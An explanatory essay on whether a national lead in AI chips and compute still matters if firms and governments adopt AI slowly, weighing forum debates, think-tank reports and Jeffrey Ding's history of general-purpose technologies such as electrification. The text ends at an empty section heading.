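# Slow adoption of AI and the strategic value of compute and hardware leads

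## The question and the terms it needs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and study artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A country or company that can use more or better chips than a rival has a hardware lead. Since 2022 the United States has tried to preserve its lead with export controls, rules that require a licence to sell certain chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Much of the case for the controls depends on AI soon mattering a great deal to economies and armies. But some analysts expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms and governments are slow to reorganise around a new technology. If they are right, does a hardware lead still matter?

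David Manheim mostly answered no in the forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* (2025). He argued that if AI transforms the world before about 2028, new chip factories will open too late to affect the outcome. If AI instead adds roughly 1 to 5% to annual growth by 2030, the models will have spread everywhere long before the extra growth gives any country a decisive edge, and the gains will go to whoever uses the models most. He treated chips as a form of capital, which moves to wherever it earns the most, so a ban only raises their price.

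A commenter who works on chip export policy replied that Manheim had separated two connected issues, because chip supply limits how much AI a country can run. A country with ten times its rival's compute could run ten times as many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), even if the rival's models were just as good. Manheim kept his view of chip factories but partly conceded the point about export controls, after another commenter, Erich Grunewald, persuaded him that Chinese firms could not simply rent the compute they couldn't buy.

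### What compute does

Training builds a model by running vast amounts of text, images or other data through chips, which adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. The developer pays for this once per model. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a task, and its cost grows with every user. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the compute that inference needs as roughly the size of the model multiplied by the number of copies running. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but users ask for so many that most AI compute already went to inference when the paper was written. Amazon's cloud business said inference made up 90% of its own workload.

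Developers also spend a substantial amount of compute on experiments, which are trial runs that test whether a new algorithm or mix of data works before they commit to a full-sized model. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of each company's spending on compute for research and development.

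Slow adoption affects inference more directly than the other uses of compute. If most firms have found little for AI to do, they need few chips, and a country with a tenth of its rival's compute may have plenty. Having less compute starts to matter only as use spreads. Training a better model earns little until people use the model, and rivals can copy it in the meantime. Experiments hardly depend on outside users as long as investors keep paying for them, because the AI lab uses the results itself.

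A lab can therefore adopt AI quickly while everyone else adopts it slowly. This makes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, compatible with slow adoption in the wider economy. According to *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. Share of code is at best a rough guide to research speed, because someone still has to decide what to try and experiments still need chips.

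### Four speeds

People often talk about AI progress as if it had a single pace. It has at least four, and they need not move together.

Benchmarks track how fast models improve. They don't measure adoption, the uptake of AI by people, firms and governments, which depends on both how many use AI and how much work they give it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study cited in *AI as Normal Technology*. This 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute is the main statement of the view that AI will diffuse gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from "innovation", which is turning methods into products, and from adoption. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so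 a sudden advance in methods need not have a sudden economic effect.

Some people think the first two speeds are more closely linked than this. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* recounts an interview in which Patel suggested that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people use when the models can't yet do the job. He argued that taking on an AI should be much easier than hiring a person, so if firms hold back, perhaps the product isn't good enough. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that adoption is fast, but not infinitely fast. If Patel is right, today's slow uptake is weak evidence of how firms will respond to much better models.

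Copying is the spread of capabilities from one developer to another. It can happen through published research, imitation or theft. It can also happen through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them, and through distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI points out that a lab at the frontier must spend heavily to learn which ideas work at scale, while a lab some way behind can avoid much of that expense by watching what succeeds. But copying cannot supply the hardware needed to run the copy for millions of people.

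Catching up in chipmaking is probably the slowest of the four. In the discussion under *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, one commenter estimated that a chip factory takes two to three years to build in Taiwan and four in Arizona. Manheim counted five years for Arizona, from the announcement to the first chips. The machines used in these factories take much longer to master. SMEE, a Chinese maker of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, still had almost no market share 23 years after it was founded. A country that cannot make advanced chips may still buy, rent or smuggle them, so its access to compute can improve faster than its factories do.

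AI models can be developed and copied quickly even when adoption and chipmaking are slow. Suppose a developer builds a model that reads medical scans better than radiologists do, and a rival country distils a nearly equal model from it within six months. Hospitals in both countries need fifteen years to change their procedures, staffing and liability rules, and the rival's chip industry needs twelve years to match the leader's. The six-month lead in models has almost no value, because hardly any hospitals use the model in that time. The chip lead has some value because it lets the leader's hospitals use the model for more of their work during the years of partial adoption, but it ends before adoption is complete. If the rival's chip industry needed twenty years instead, the leader would have more chips throughout the transition.

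The slow half of that example has precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, even as AI research advanced quickly. Safety was a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail. These are high-stakes uses, though, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly an office might adopt a writing or coding tool.

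### Why compute came to look decisive

One reason was an observed regularity. Researchers found that a model's error at predicting the next word falls as a power of the compute they train it with. If L is the error and C the compute, L is proportional to C^(−a) for some small positive number a, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. Such "scaling laws" made progress look like something a developer could buy, and developers bought it: Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. (The laws are much less reliable about when a model will master a particular task.)

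The supply chain for these chips is also very narrow. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to figures Sastry and colleagues collected in 2024. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, which weakens Nvidia's hold on design but not ASML's monopoly. Chips are also physical objects, so a chip that one user is running is unavailable to others and its owner can switch it off, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.

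The idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, turned this into a national strategy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how the phrase caught on in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, along with "short timelines" and "fast takeoff". "Short timelines" was the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, was close, and "fast takeoff" was the belief that it would arrive suddenly. Anyone who believed in all three had reason to sacrifice almost anything for a small head start, and chips were the input a government could most easily withhold.

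Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) disputes the premises, arguing that AI development has no clear finish line and that rivals will reproduce whatever the leader builds; the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because four years would be a very long lead in AI models, where analysts usually measure leads in months.

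### The two positions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread, argues against relying on chips in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of national power, he argues, a policy of withholding chips loses much of its benefit while its drawbacks grow, because the rival has time to build its own chip industry and escape later controls. He doubts that even AI labs can skip the slow process of adoption. When three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, the team for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output and had to redefine its engineers' role. An army or a whole economy would have to make such adjustments many thousands of times.

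Ding was replying to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that compute is essential for building the best models and serving them to customers. More compute also allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as models do more of the research. *2028* also claims that new military capabilities "will not diffuse slowly" and that a government could field them within weeks. Ding answers that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic sells frontier models and stands to gain if its Chinese competitors lack chips, which is a reason to check its claims but not to think them false.

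Another argument for compute doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published in April 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year. He still thought total compute would matter enormously, because it drives economic transformation. People who expect slow adoption have most reason to worry about this argument, since more adoption means more inference.

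The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both Anthropic and Ding reject the image of a finish line. Anthropic accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster, and Ding allows that recursive self-improvement could make AI unlike earlier technologies. They disagree mostly about what will happen over the next ten or twenty years.

The strategic value of a compute lead depends largely on what limits adoption. If firms can get all the AI capacity they want and still struggle to find a use for it, a country with fewer chips loses little. If they have to wait for capacity, or developers ration their best models, then the supply of chips is limiting adoption. The value of the lead also depends on how large a model people need for ordinary work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests that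 smaller models, built without the most advanced chips, will become more valuable as firms adopt them for specific jobs. Heim has said, in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, that designs needing little compute would challenge export controls more than the newer reasoning models do.

The strongest evidence for the compute side would be that AI was greatly speeding up AI research. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warns in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) that if systems can rapidly improve themselves, and developing them still takes huge amounts of compute, energy and money, countries outside the leading group may never catch up. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would do little to help them close the gap.

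The two futures also require different measures of a hardware lead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which treats the contest as a race to AGI, argues for measuring whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single lab to match American capabilities, rather than counting national totals. If AI is instead spreading slowly through many workplaces, the national total is the right measure. A country could be far behind on that total and still equip one excellent lab.

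## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread and who gained

Ding's doubts about relying on chips come from his work on economic history. Political scientists used to explain the rise of great powers mainly by "leading sectors", the fast-growing new industries of each period, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century and chemicals in the nineteenth. They argued that a country rose by making the breakthroughs in such an industry and keeping rivals out of it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who summed up what a country needed as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". On this theory, AI and advanced chips are the obvious leading sectors today, and a government should guard them.

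Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives a different explanation. A general-purpose technology keeps improving for decades and has uses in most industries, but it brings benefits only after those industries have made further inventions and changes. Ding argues that no country can monopolise something so broad, though countries differ in how quickly they spread it through ordinary businesses. The one that does this best raises productivity across its economy, and in time it can turn the resulting wealth into military strength and influence. The process often takes four or five decades.

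Ding studies skills more closely than any other part of this process. He writes that when the aim is wide adoption, it is "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". An engineering discipline turns what a few pioneers know into standard methods that firms without such pioneers can use. Ding calls the schools and training systems that do this "skill infrastructure". Its form has changed over time, but in each period it gave more people the knowledge to apply the new technology.

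### Three industrial revolutions

Britain's cotton mills grew fastest in the First Industrial Revolution, but Ding gives more credit to the slower spread of iron machinery through the rest of British industry. In Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview about the book, he pointed out that France also produced many of the major breakthroughs. Britain, however, had more people who understood applied mechanics, some of whom had learned it from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes.

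Between about 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain, though Germany led the world in chemistry and American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Ding explained in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that American manufacturers were better at spreading the use of interchangeable parts, from sewing machines to bicycles and many other products. Public land-grant universities across the country trained the mechanical engineers who made this possible.

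Japan was expected to overtake the United States but never did. By the 1980s its firms dominated consumer electronics and some key semiconductor components, and its productivity had reached about 90% of the American level, but it then stalled. Ding argues that Japan was slow to adopt computers, especially in services, because it trained too few software engineers. Its education ministry controlled the curriculum and concentrated on a few centres of excellence, and the country let in little foreign talent. American universities could set up computer science courses as they saw fit, and immigrants filled many of the software engineering jobs.

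In a roundtable on *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang thought no theory of technology was needed to explain Japan's failure, because a country with so many fewer people was never likely to match the American economy. Ding replied that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together. On that basis Japan came close. In the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American figure, and its total output reached 71%. These figures show that Japan was a serious challenger, but not that a shortage of software engineers stopped it. Ding told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part.

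Japan's strength in chips didn't make it the leading economy. But Japanese companies sold their components abroad, so American firms could build and use computers without making every part themselves. Japan led in making some kinds of chip, whereas export controls are meant to create a lead in access to chips. Japan's experience is good evidence that a country can have plenty of hardware and still fail to use it, but much weaker evidence about a country that can't get the hardware.

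### The United States and China

Ding (2023) applied the theory to China in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee. He distinguished "innovation capacity", the ability to produce breakthroughs, from "diffusion capacity", the ability to spread them through the economy. He cited the Soviet Union as a warning. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, but its planned economy gave ordinary firms little reason to adopt the results.

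To compare China with the United States, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on science and technology, into innovation and diffusion. For example, he counted the research spending of a country's top three firms under innovation and links between businesses and universities under diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. The table adds some of his other measures.

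| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation capacity (2020) | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average rank on diffusion capacity (2020) | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology (2017) | 16 | 83 |
| Firms using cloud computing (2018) | Over 85% | Less than half the US rate |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–2021) | 159 | 29 |

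Ding called this gap between China's two scores a "diffusion deficit". He concluded that most observers overrate China and that the American lead in AI should last. He also cited a finding that signs of circulating knowledge, such as the number of books published about a technology, predicted later productivity better than research spending and patents did.

The figures all predate ChatGPT. The count of universities is also an odd test of this theory. Ding thinks capable engineers matter most, and a college can train thousands of them without publishing a paper at a leading conference.

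Spreading a technology is partly a matter of having enough hardware to run it, and two of Ding's points reflect this. A firm that adopts cloud computing is renting someone's servers, so a country short of chips will find it harder to raise that score. And when ChinaTalk's hosts asked Ding what he would do if he ran American AI policy, he suggested widening access to compute for universities and for small and medium-sized businesses.

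### The forty-year delay in factory electrification

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David replied with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which argued that electricity had also taken a long time to raise productivity.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. For nearly forty years after that, electricity did little for measured productivity. Beger, in *The Installation Trap*, a newsletter essay, gives the share of mechanical power in American factories that came from electric motors: 5% in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Productivity growth in manufacturing hardly changed between 1899 and 1919, even as motors took over half the work. In the decade after 1919 it jumped to 5.3% a year. (The measure is total factor productivity,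 or output relative to the labour and capital that go into it.)

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had been designed around steam power. One large engine turned shafts throughout the building, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. When owners first switched to electricity, most replaced the engine but kept the shafts, belts and floor plan, so they gained little. Electricity's main advantage was that each machine could have its own small motor, which let engineers arrange the machines in the order the work required. To do this, owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and find new ways to control the process. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained them. Owners whose old buildings still worked had little reason to make these changes quickly.

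The timing fits this explanation but can't prove it, because other things about American industry were also changing in the 1920s. The timing also complicates the link with Ding's theory, because the United States had overtaken Britain by 1914, before electricity had done much for American factories. His account of the period therefore relies mainly on interchangeable parts, even though in the Economic Innovation Group interview he names electricity as the general-purpose technology usually associated with the period.

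Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their main historical parallel. In his testimony, Ding drew on that work to warn that a military can be first to field an advanced system and still take a long time to adopt it across all its branches and units. But people who quote him tend to leave out that his argument is about economic growth, and that he allowed it may be right to put innovation first when the concern is military power or control of global supply chains. Those are two of the main reasons governments give for restricting chips.

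### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor built partly on Ding's work. Their framework in *AI as Normal Technology* has four stages because they split adoption in two. People first learn to use a product, and organisations later rebuild their work and rules around it. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Large language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and software tailored to each person would be the final adaptation.

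Different things slow research and product development. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades, and new methods have sometimes had to wait for better hardware. The main difficulty with products is reliability. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to learn from real roads and could expand each trial only as far as was safe. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool that predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

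Early use depends on habits. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reported that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Adapting institutions is the least predictable stage, because many parties have to agree. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

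The figure for thinking models is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it seems. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which decided by itself when to think, and use of these models rose sharply. So at least part of the slow uptake came from a badly designed menu rather than people's habits, and OpenAI could fix that in one release, much faster than air traffic control could be changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so in a debate about chips it can't support a claim that armies will adopt AI slowly. Their argument for slow adoption also doesn't depend on slow progress in AI, because the barriers they describe lie outside the models.

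### When the network already exists

The main objection to all these parallels is that AI has a head start. Edison had to build power stations and string wires, whereas an AI company can reach a billion people through phones and computers they already own. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, made a broader version of this objection to Ding, arguing that the United States now has an integrated national economy, a venture capital industry and long experience of financing new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a tool isn't the same as using it for real work, though they grant that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

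Electrification gives a rough idea of how much time existing networks could save in the spread of AI. Electric motors took 17 years from the opening of Edison's first station to reach 5% of factory power, and much of that early delay came from building the power supply. AI can skip most of this delay. But between 1899 and 1919, motors grew to provide half of American factory power with little gain in productivity growth, and factories would have needed redesigning even with a better network. These figures suggest that existing networks would shorten the wait for productivity gains by years but still leave a couple of decades of reorganisation.

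That estimate assumes that people do all the reorganising. People had to draw up the new floor plans for motors, but an AI agent can itself rewrite a firm's software, draft new procedures and teach the staff to follow them. In their joint roundtable review of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be unique in driving its own diffusion. Ding answered in the Economic Innovation Group interview that people would still have to monitor and deploy the systems and that organisations would still have to change.

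Ding is probably right about hospital boards and liability law. His claim about engineers is harder to defend, because his theory treats them as the scarce resource and AI can increasingly do their work. If Japan in 1990 had been able to run a million AI software engineers on rented servers, its universities would have mattered less and its supply of servers would have mattered a great deal. If AI can substitute for missing skills, Ding's emphasis on skills supports having more compute.

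AI's later effects are also hard to predict from a slow start. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. With electricity, productivity growth was flat for two decades and then rose sharply, so an observer in 1915 who had looked only at that measure would have had little reason to expect the surge of the 1920s.

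### Compute as oil or steel

People who want to preserve the American chip lead tend to compare compute to oil and steel instead. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, the US State Department's Pax Silica Declaration opens by giving compute the place those two had in the twentieth century. The fullest version of the comparison is *Compute is a Strategic Resource* by Erich Grunewald, who also argued with Manheim about renting compute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published it in 2025.

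Grunewald argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful in both the economy and war. He reports that a top Nvidia chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as one had five years earlier, because demand far exceeded supply. OpenAI was spending nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. By his figures, the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%, and he argues that advanced chip production is more concentrated than oil production was during the Second World War. As for control, the Allies limited Germany's and Japan's access to oil, and the United States embargoed sales to Japan in 1941.

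High prices and long queues show that companies badly want chips, but not that the chips will change the balance of power. When the essay appeared in a newsletter, one reader asked where the productivity gains were and complained that Grunewald had inferred strategic importance from the concentration of the resource. The question is fair, though David's history suggests that missing gains in the early decades prove little.

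Manheim drew the opposite lesson from oil. In the discussion under *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, he argued that the long-term winners were the countries that used oil to build industry before the Second World War and could then draw on a controlled supply, rather than the companies that made fortunes pumping or refining it. Grunewald had already objected that oil had no equivalent of ASML's monopoly. Manheim answered that Standard Oil in the late 1800s and the "Seven Sisters", the group of companies that dominated the trade in the 1950s, had held roughly similar power. Grunewald later disputed the analogy itself, pointing out that oil did more than help economies grow, because armies in the Second World War could not fight without it.

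Japan's history supports both of them. After 1945 it had almost no oil and became one of the richest countries in the world by importing it, which is Manheim's point about users. It also had almost no oil in 1941, but that year the countries able to withhold the supply chose to do so, and the embargo threatened to immobilise its navy. Within months Japan went to war, partly to seize oil fields in South-East Asia, which shows that a successful embargo can provoke a war.

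Manheim had also used Russian oil to argue that sanctions can't stop trade and can only shift prices. The commenter who works on chip export policy replied that the shift had been costly. Through 2024 and 2025, Russia had to sell its oil at about $15 to $20 a barrel below the international benchmark, while also paying for longer routes and a "shadow fleet" of tankers. This is good evidence that controls can have an effect even when they are partly evaded. The comparison with chips is awkward, though, because Russia is selling oil and China is trying to buy chips. Sanctions reduce Russia's revenue, whereas chip controls make China pay more and may also leave it with less, depending on how much smugglers and cloud companies can supply.

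*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), by Ding and Dafoe, sets out several reasons why a good might deserve a government's special attention. An industry may be so hard to enter that early leaders keep their advantage, a good may benefit the rest of the economy or the armed forces in ways its price doesn't reflect, or a country may depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Oil strongly meets all of these tests, while chips count because of dependency. The reasons can also conflict, as Winston Churchill found when deciding whether to convert the British navy to oil, which promised better ships but left them reliant on imported fuel. Ding accepts that chips are strategic but doubts that withholding them is a good way to win a contest over a general-purpose technology.

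The Payne Institute's *The Importance of Military Steel Production in Large-Scale Conflicts* quotes John D. Morgan, who in 1949 called the steel industry "perhaps the best single barometer" of a nation's potential for war. He meant the capacity to keep making ships and weapons as the enemy destroys them. Compute resembles steel capacity in that a country with more of it can do more work every day. But while crude oil stays useful for as long as it is in the ground, a chip loses much of its value once better ones arrive, so a country that wants to keep a hardware lead has to keep buying new chips.

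Owning the hardware may not be enough either. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks whether any country can become an "AI oil state" by hosting data centres, as the United Arab Emirates hopes to do with American chips. Unlike an oil exporter, which sells its own oil, a country that imports its chips still depends on the supplier for the next generation, much as Churchill's navy depended on foreign wells.

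### Few cases, and none that could do research

Ding studied three industrial revolutions, and his theory could fit all three and still be wrong. One chapter of his book also tests a single link in the theory, between software engineering skills and the spread of computers, across a larger group of countries. Nobody can test the whole chain from skills to world leadership this way, because only a few great powers have ever overtaken one another. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, Ding said he was asking how technology produced Britain's rise, if technology was the main cause, rather than offering a complete explanation of it.

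Drezner's sharpest criticism in the roundtable was that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Twenty or so years ago, for example, forecasters expected nanotechnology to transform everything. Ding's own choices also lend the criticism some support. The usual list is steam, electricity and the computer, but his first two cases rest on iron machinery and interchangeable parts. There may be good historical reasons for choosing them, but an analyst who picks the technology after seeing which country won has more freedom than one who must pick it beforehand. Ding has suggested one early test, which is to see how wide a range of fields cites a technology's patents. Machine learning patents are cited by patents from a wider range of fields than biotechnology patents are.

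No earlier general-purpose technology could do research, and better history can't solve this problem with the comparison. Microscopes and computers made scientists more productive, but a scientist still had to think of the experiment. AI systems now do part of that work, including in research on AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement arrived. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. Anthropic's report on how much of its code Claude now writes makes that judgement somewhat harder to rely on.

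Ding told the Economic Innovation Group that he reasons about AI by analogy, while people in the labs reason from what they see it doing. He didn't think either approach was definitively wrong, and wanted to see the two combined more.

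## What a hardware lead is worth when adoption is slow

Economic history doesn't settle how much chips are worth while organisations are still learning to use AI. Manheim argued that chip policy comes too late if AI takes off soon and matters little if AI spreads gradually. He gave most of his attention to the gradual case, which is the most relevant to anyone who expects slow adoption.

### Where the chips go

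Manheim thought that cheap electricity could make up for weaker chips. He argued that if Chinese chips did a quarter as much work per unit of electricity as Western ones, they would still be the better choice for inference as long as Chinese electricity cost less than a quarter as much, so China could end up with more of the data centres. But he didn't think the location of data centres would matter much, because their distance from users matters for almost nothing except high-frequency trading. If OpenAI would pay twice as much for compute as Chinese companies would, the data centres would serve OpenAI.

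On this view, the advantage goes to whoever has the most valuable uses for AI and is free to pursue them. Manheim imagined that Chinese companies could automate their factories with AI agents but American companies could not. The Chinese companies would then pay for the models and get the growth. If Americans couldn't pay for AI psychologists, they would miss out on cheaper mental health care however many chips their country owned. He concluded that the real race was over deregulation and economic growth.

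The electricity calculation is the weakest step because it leaves out the cost of the chips themselves, and a buyer of weaker chips needs more of them. In the commentary republished as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. China would also use more energy and find it harder to get so many chips to work together.

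Speed may matter more than cheap power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centres, covering construction, chips, taxes, revenue and timing, and found that "time to power", or how soon a site can get electricity, matters most. This fits Manheim's general view that investors go where returns are highest. But opening a year late can cost more than expensive electricity only if compute is scarce enough for customers to pay heavily for it in the meantime.

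ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* had made a similar argument in 2023. It held that neither hardware nor software would give the West a lasting lead, and that governments should concentrate on spreading AI through the economy. It also suggested that China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. In the spring of 2025, Heim still put China's best AI chips about four years behind the American state of the art, and they contained parts that TSMC had made in Taiwan. The advice about spreading AI may have been good, but the hardware lead lasted longer than ChinaTalk had suggested.

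### What Manheim conceded

Peter Wildeford, a commenter who works on chip export policy, objected to the choice between short and long timelines because most of the plausible dates lie in between. He thought China could catch up a long way in chipmaking after 2035 but probably not before, which leaves a decade in which export controls could work. An advantage built up during that decade might also outlast it. He thought a lead of two or three years could grow through ordinary engineering, without a sudden take-off, because better AI helps engineers design chips, improve data-centre cooling and write software that uses the hardware more efficiently.

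Wildeford also argued that chips are not a commodity, because very few companies can make the best ones and the US government would keep blocking the trade. He said cheap energy couldn't make up for lacking the best chips, and reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had spent the year trying and failing to train a model on Huawei chips. He pointed out that ten times the compute means ten times as many AI agents. The arithmetic is correct, but the extra agents are valuable only if someone has work for them.

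Grunewald estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install AI chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them, so controls on chips start to affect models within a year or two. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and Grunewald thought the effect was apparent by 2023. He estimated that if new controls were introduced in 2025, those on chips could affect Chinese models in 2027 and those on equipment around 2030.

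He also explained why renting chips abroad is a poor substitute for owning them. Big AI developers usually build their own data centres or sign exclusive partnerships, because this costs less and gives them more certainty and control. Chinese developers can't form such partnerships with the large American cloud companies, and China's privacy law makes it harder for them to use foreign data centres. Most importantly, a country that rents its compute could lose it when it needs it most. The United States could cut off large Chinese customers at any time, and in a conflict a government can seize the data centres on its territory.

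Manheim came to agree that his two timelines were too simple and that controls adopted in 2025 could take effect as early as Grunewald said. He also accepted, for his own reason, that chips aren't an ordinary commodity. He reasoned that because buyers can't check whether a finished chip contains a hidden backdoor, American and Chinese companies will prefer different suppliers. Grunewald's points about renting did the most to persuade him on export controls.

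Manheim still thought that effects beginning in 2030 are no use to someone who expects the decisive events by then, and that after 2035 Chinese investment would swamp Western chip production. Grunewald doubted the second point, citing a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Manheim answered that an embargo gives China a reason to keep raising its spending for a decade or more.

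These concessions mostly concern whether China can get chips. They don't show that having fewer chips would hurt China if its firms and hospitals had little use for AI. Manheim's claim that the gains go to the best users still stands, though those users need hardware to run their models.

### One model or a whole economy

Heim argues that controls have less effect on a single training run than on all the other things a country does with AI. A country with little compute can still put enough of it into one project to train an excellent model, so a good Chinese model isn't evidence that the controls have failed. He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer units, each at a higher cost, and has less room to try new products.

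Epoch AI's comparison of company budgets partly supports this. OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI puts the figure for MiniMax at $141 million. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's. These figures imply that OpenAI outspent MiniMax about 15 to 1 on final training but about 41 to 1 on everything else, as Heim would expect. However, most of the difference in shares comes from MiniMax's video models. Without them, its share falls to 12.2%, close to OpenAI's. MiniMax is also a much smaller company and would have had less to spend even without export controls.

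In his interview with ChinaTalk, Heim described how a shortage of compute can compound. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and learns less. It also serves fewer people, perhaps 1 million instead of 10 million, so it collects less data and earns less revenue to spend on chips for the next model. Reasoning models make the shortage worse, because a model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one occupies the chips ten times as long.

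This process starts with users whom the developer can't serve. In the same interview, Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, gave a reason to doubt that China had many of them. Around the end of 2024, renting an AI chip reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. Prices would normally be higher in a country desperate for compute, so either China had more chips than people thought or its companies didn't want as many. Miller also said that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google and Microsoft had. They may have doubted that customers would pay, or feared what a chatbot might say about Xi Jinping.

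Low rents in China count against Heim's argument, because controls on a resource do little harm to a country that isn't using all it has. The worldwide market has since moved in his favour. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the newsletter Faster, Please! in August 2026 that compute was still a seller's market. He also argued that companies' adoption of AI depends partly on how much compute they can get and what it costs to run a model at scale. A worldwide shortage doesn't prove that Chinese companies are short of compute, but it makes idle chips in China less likely than in 2024.

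### What happens as compute gets cheaper

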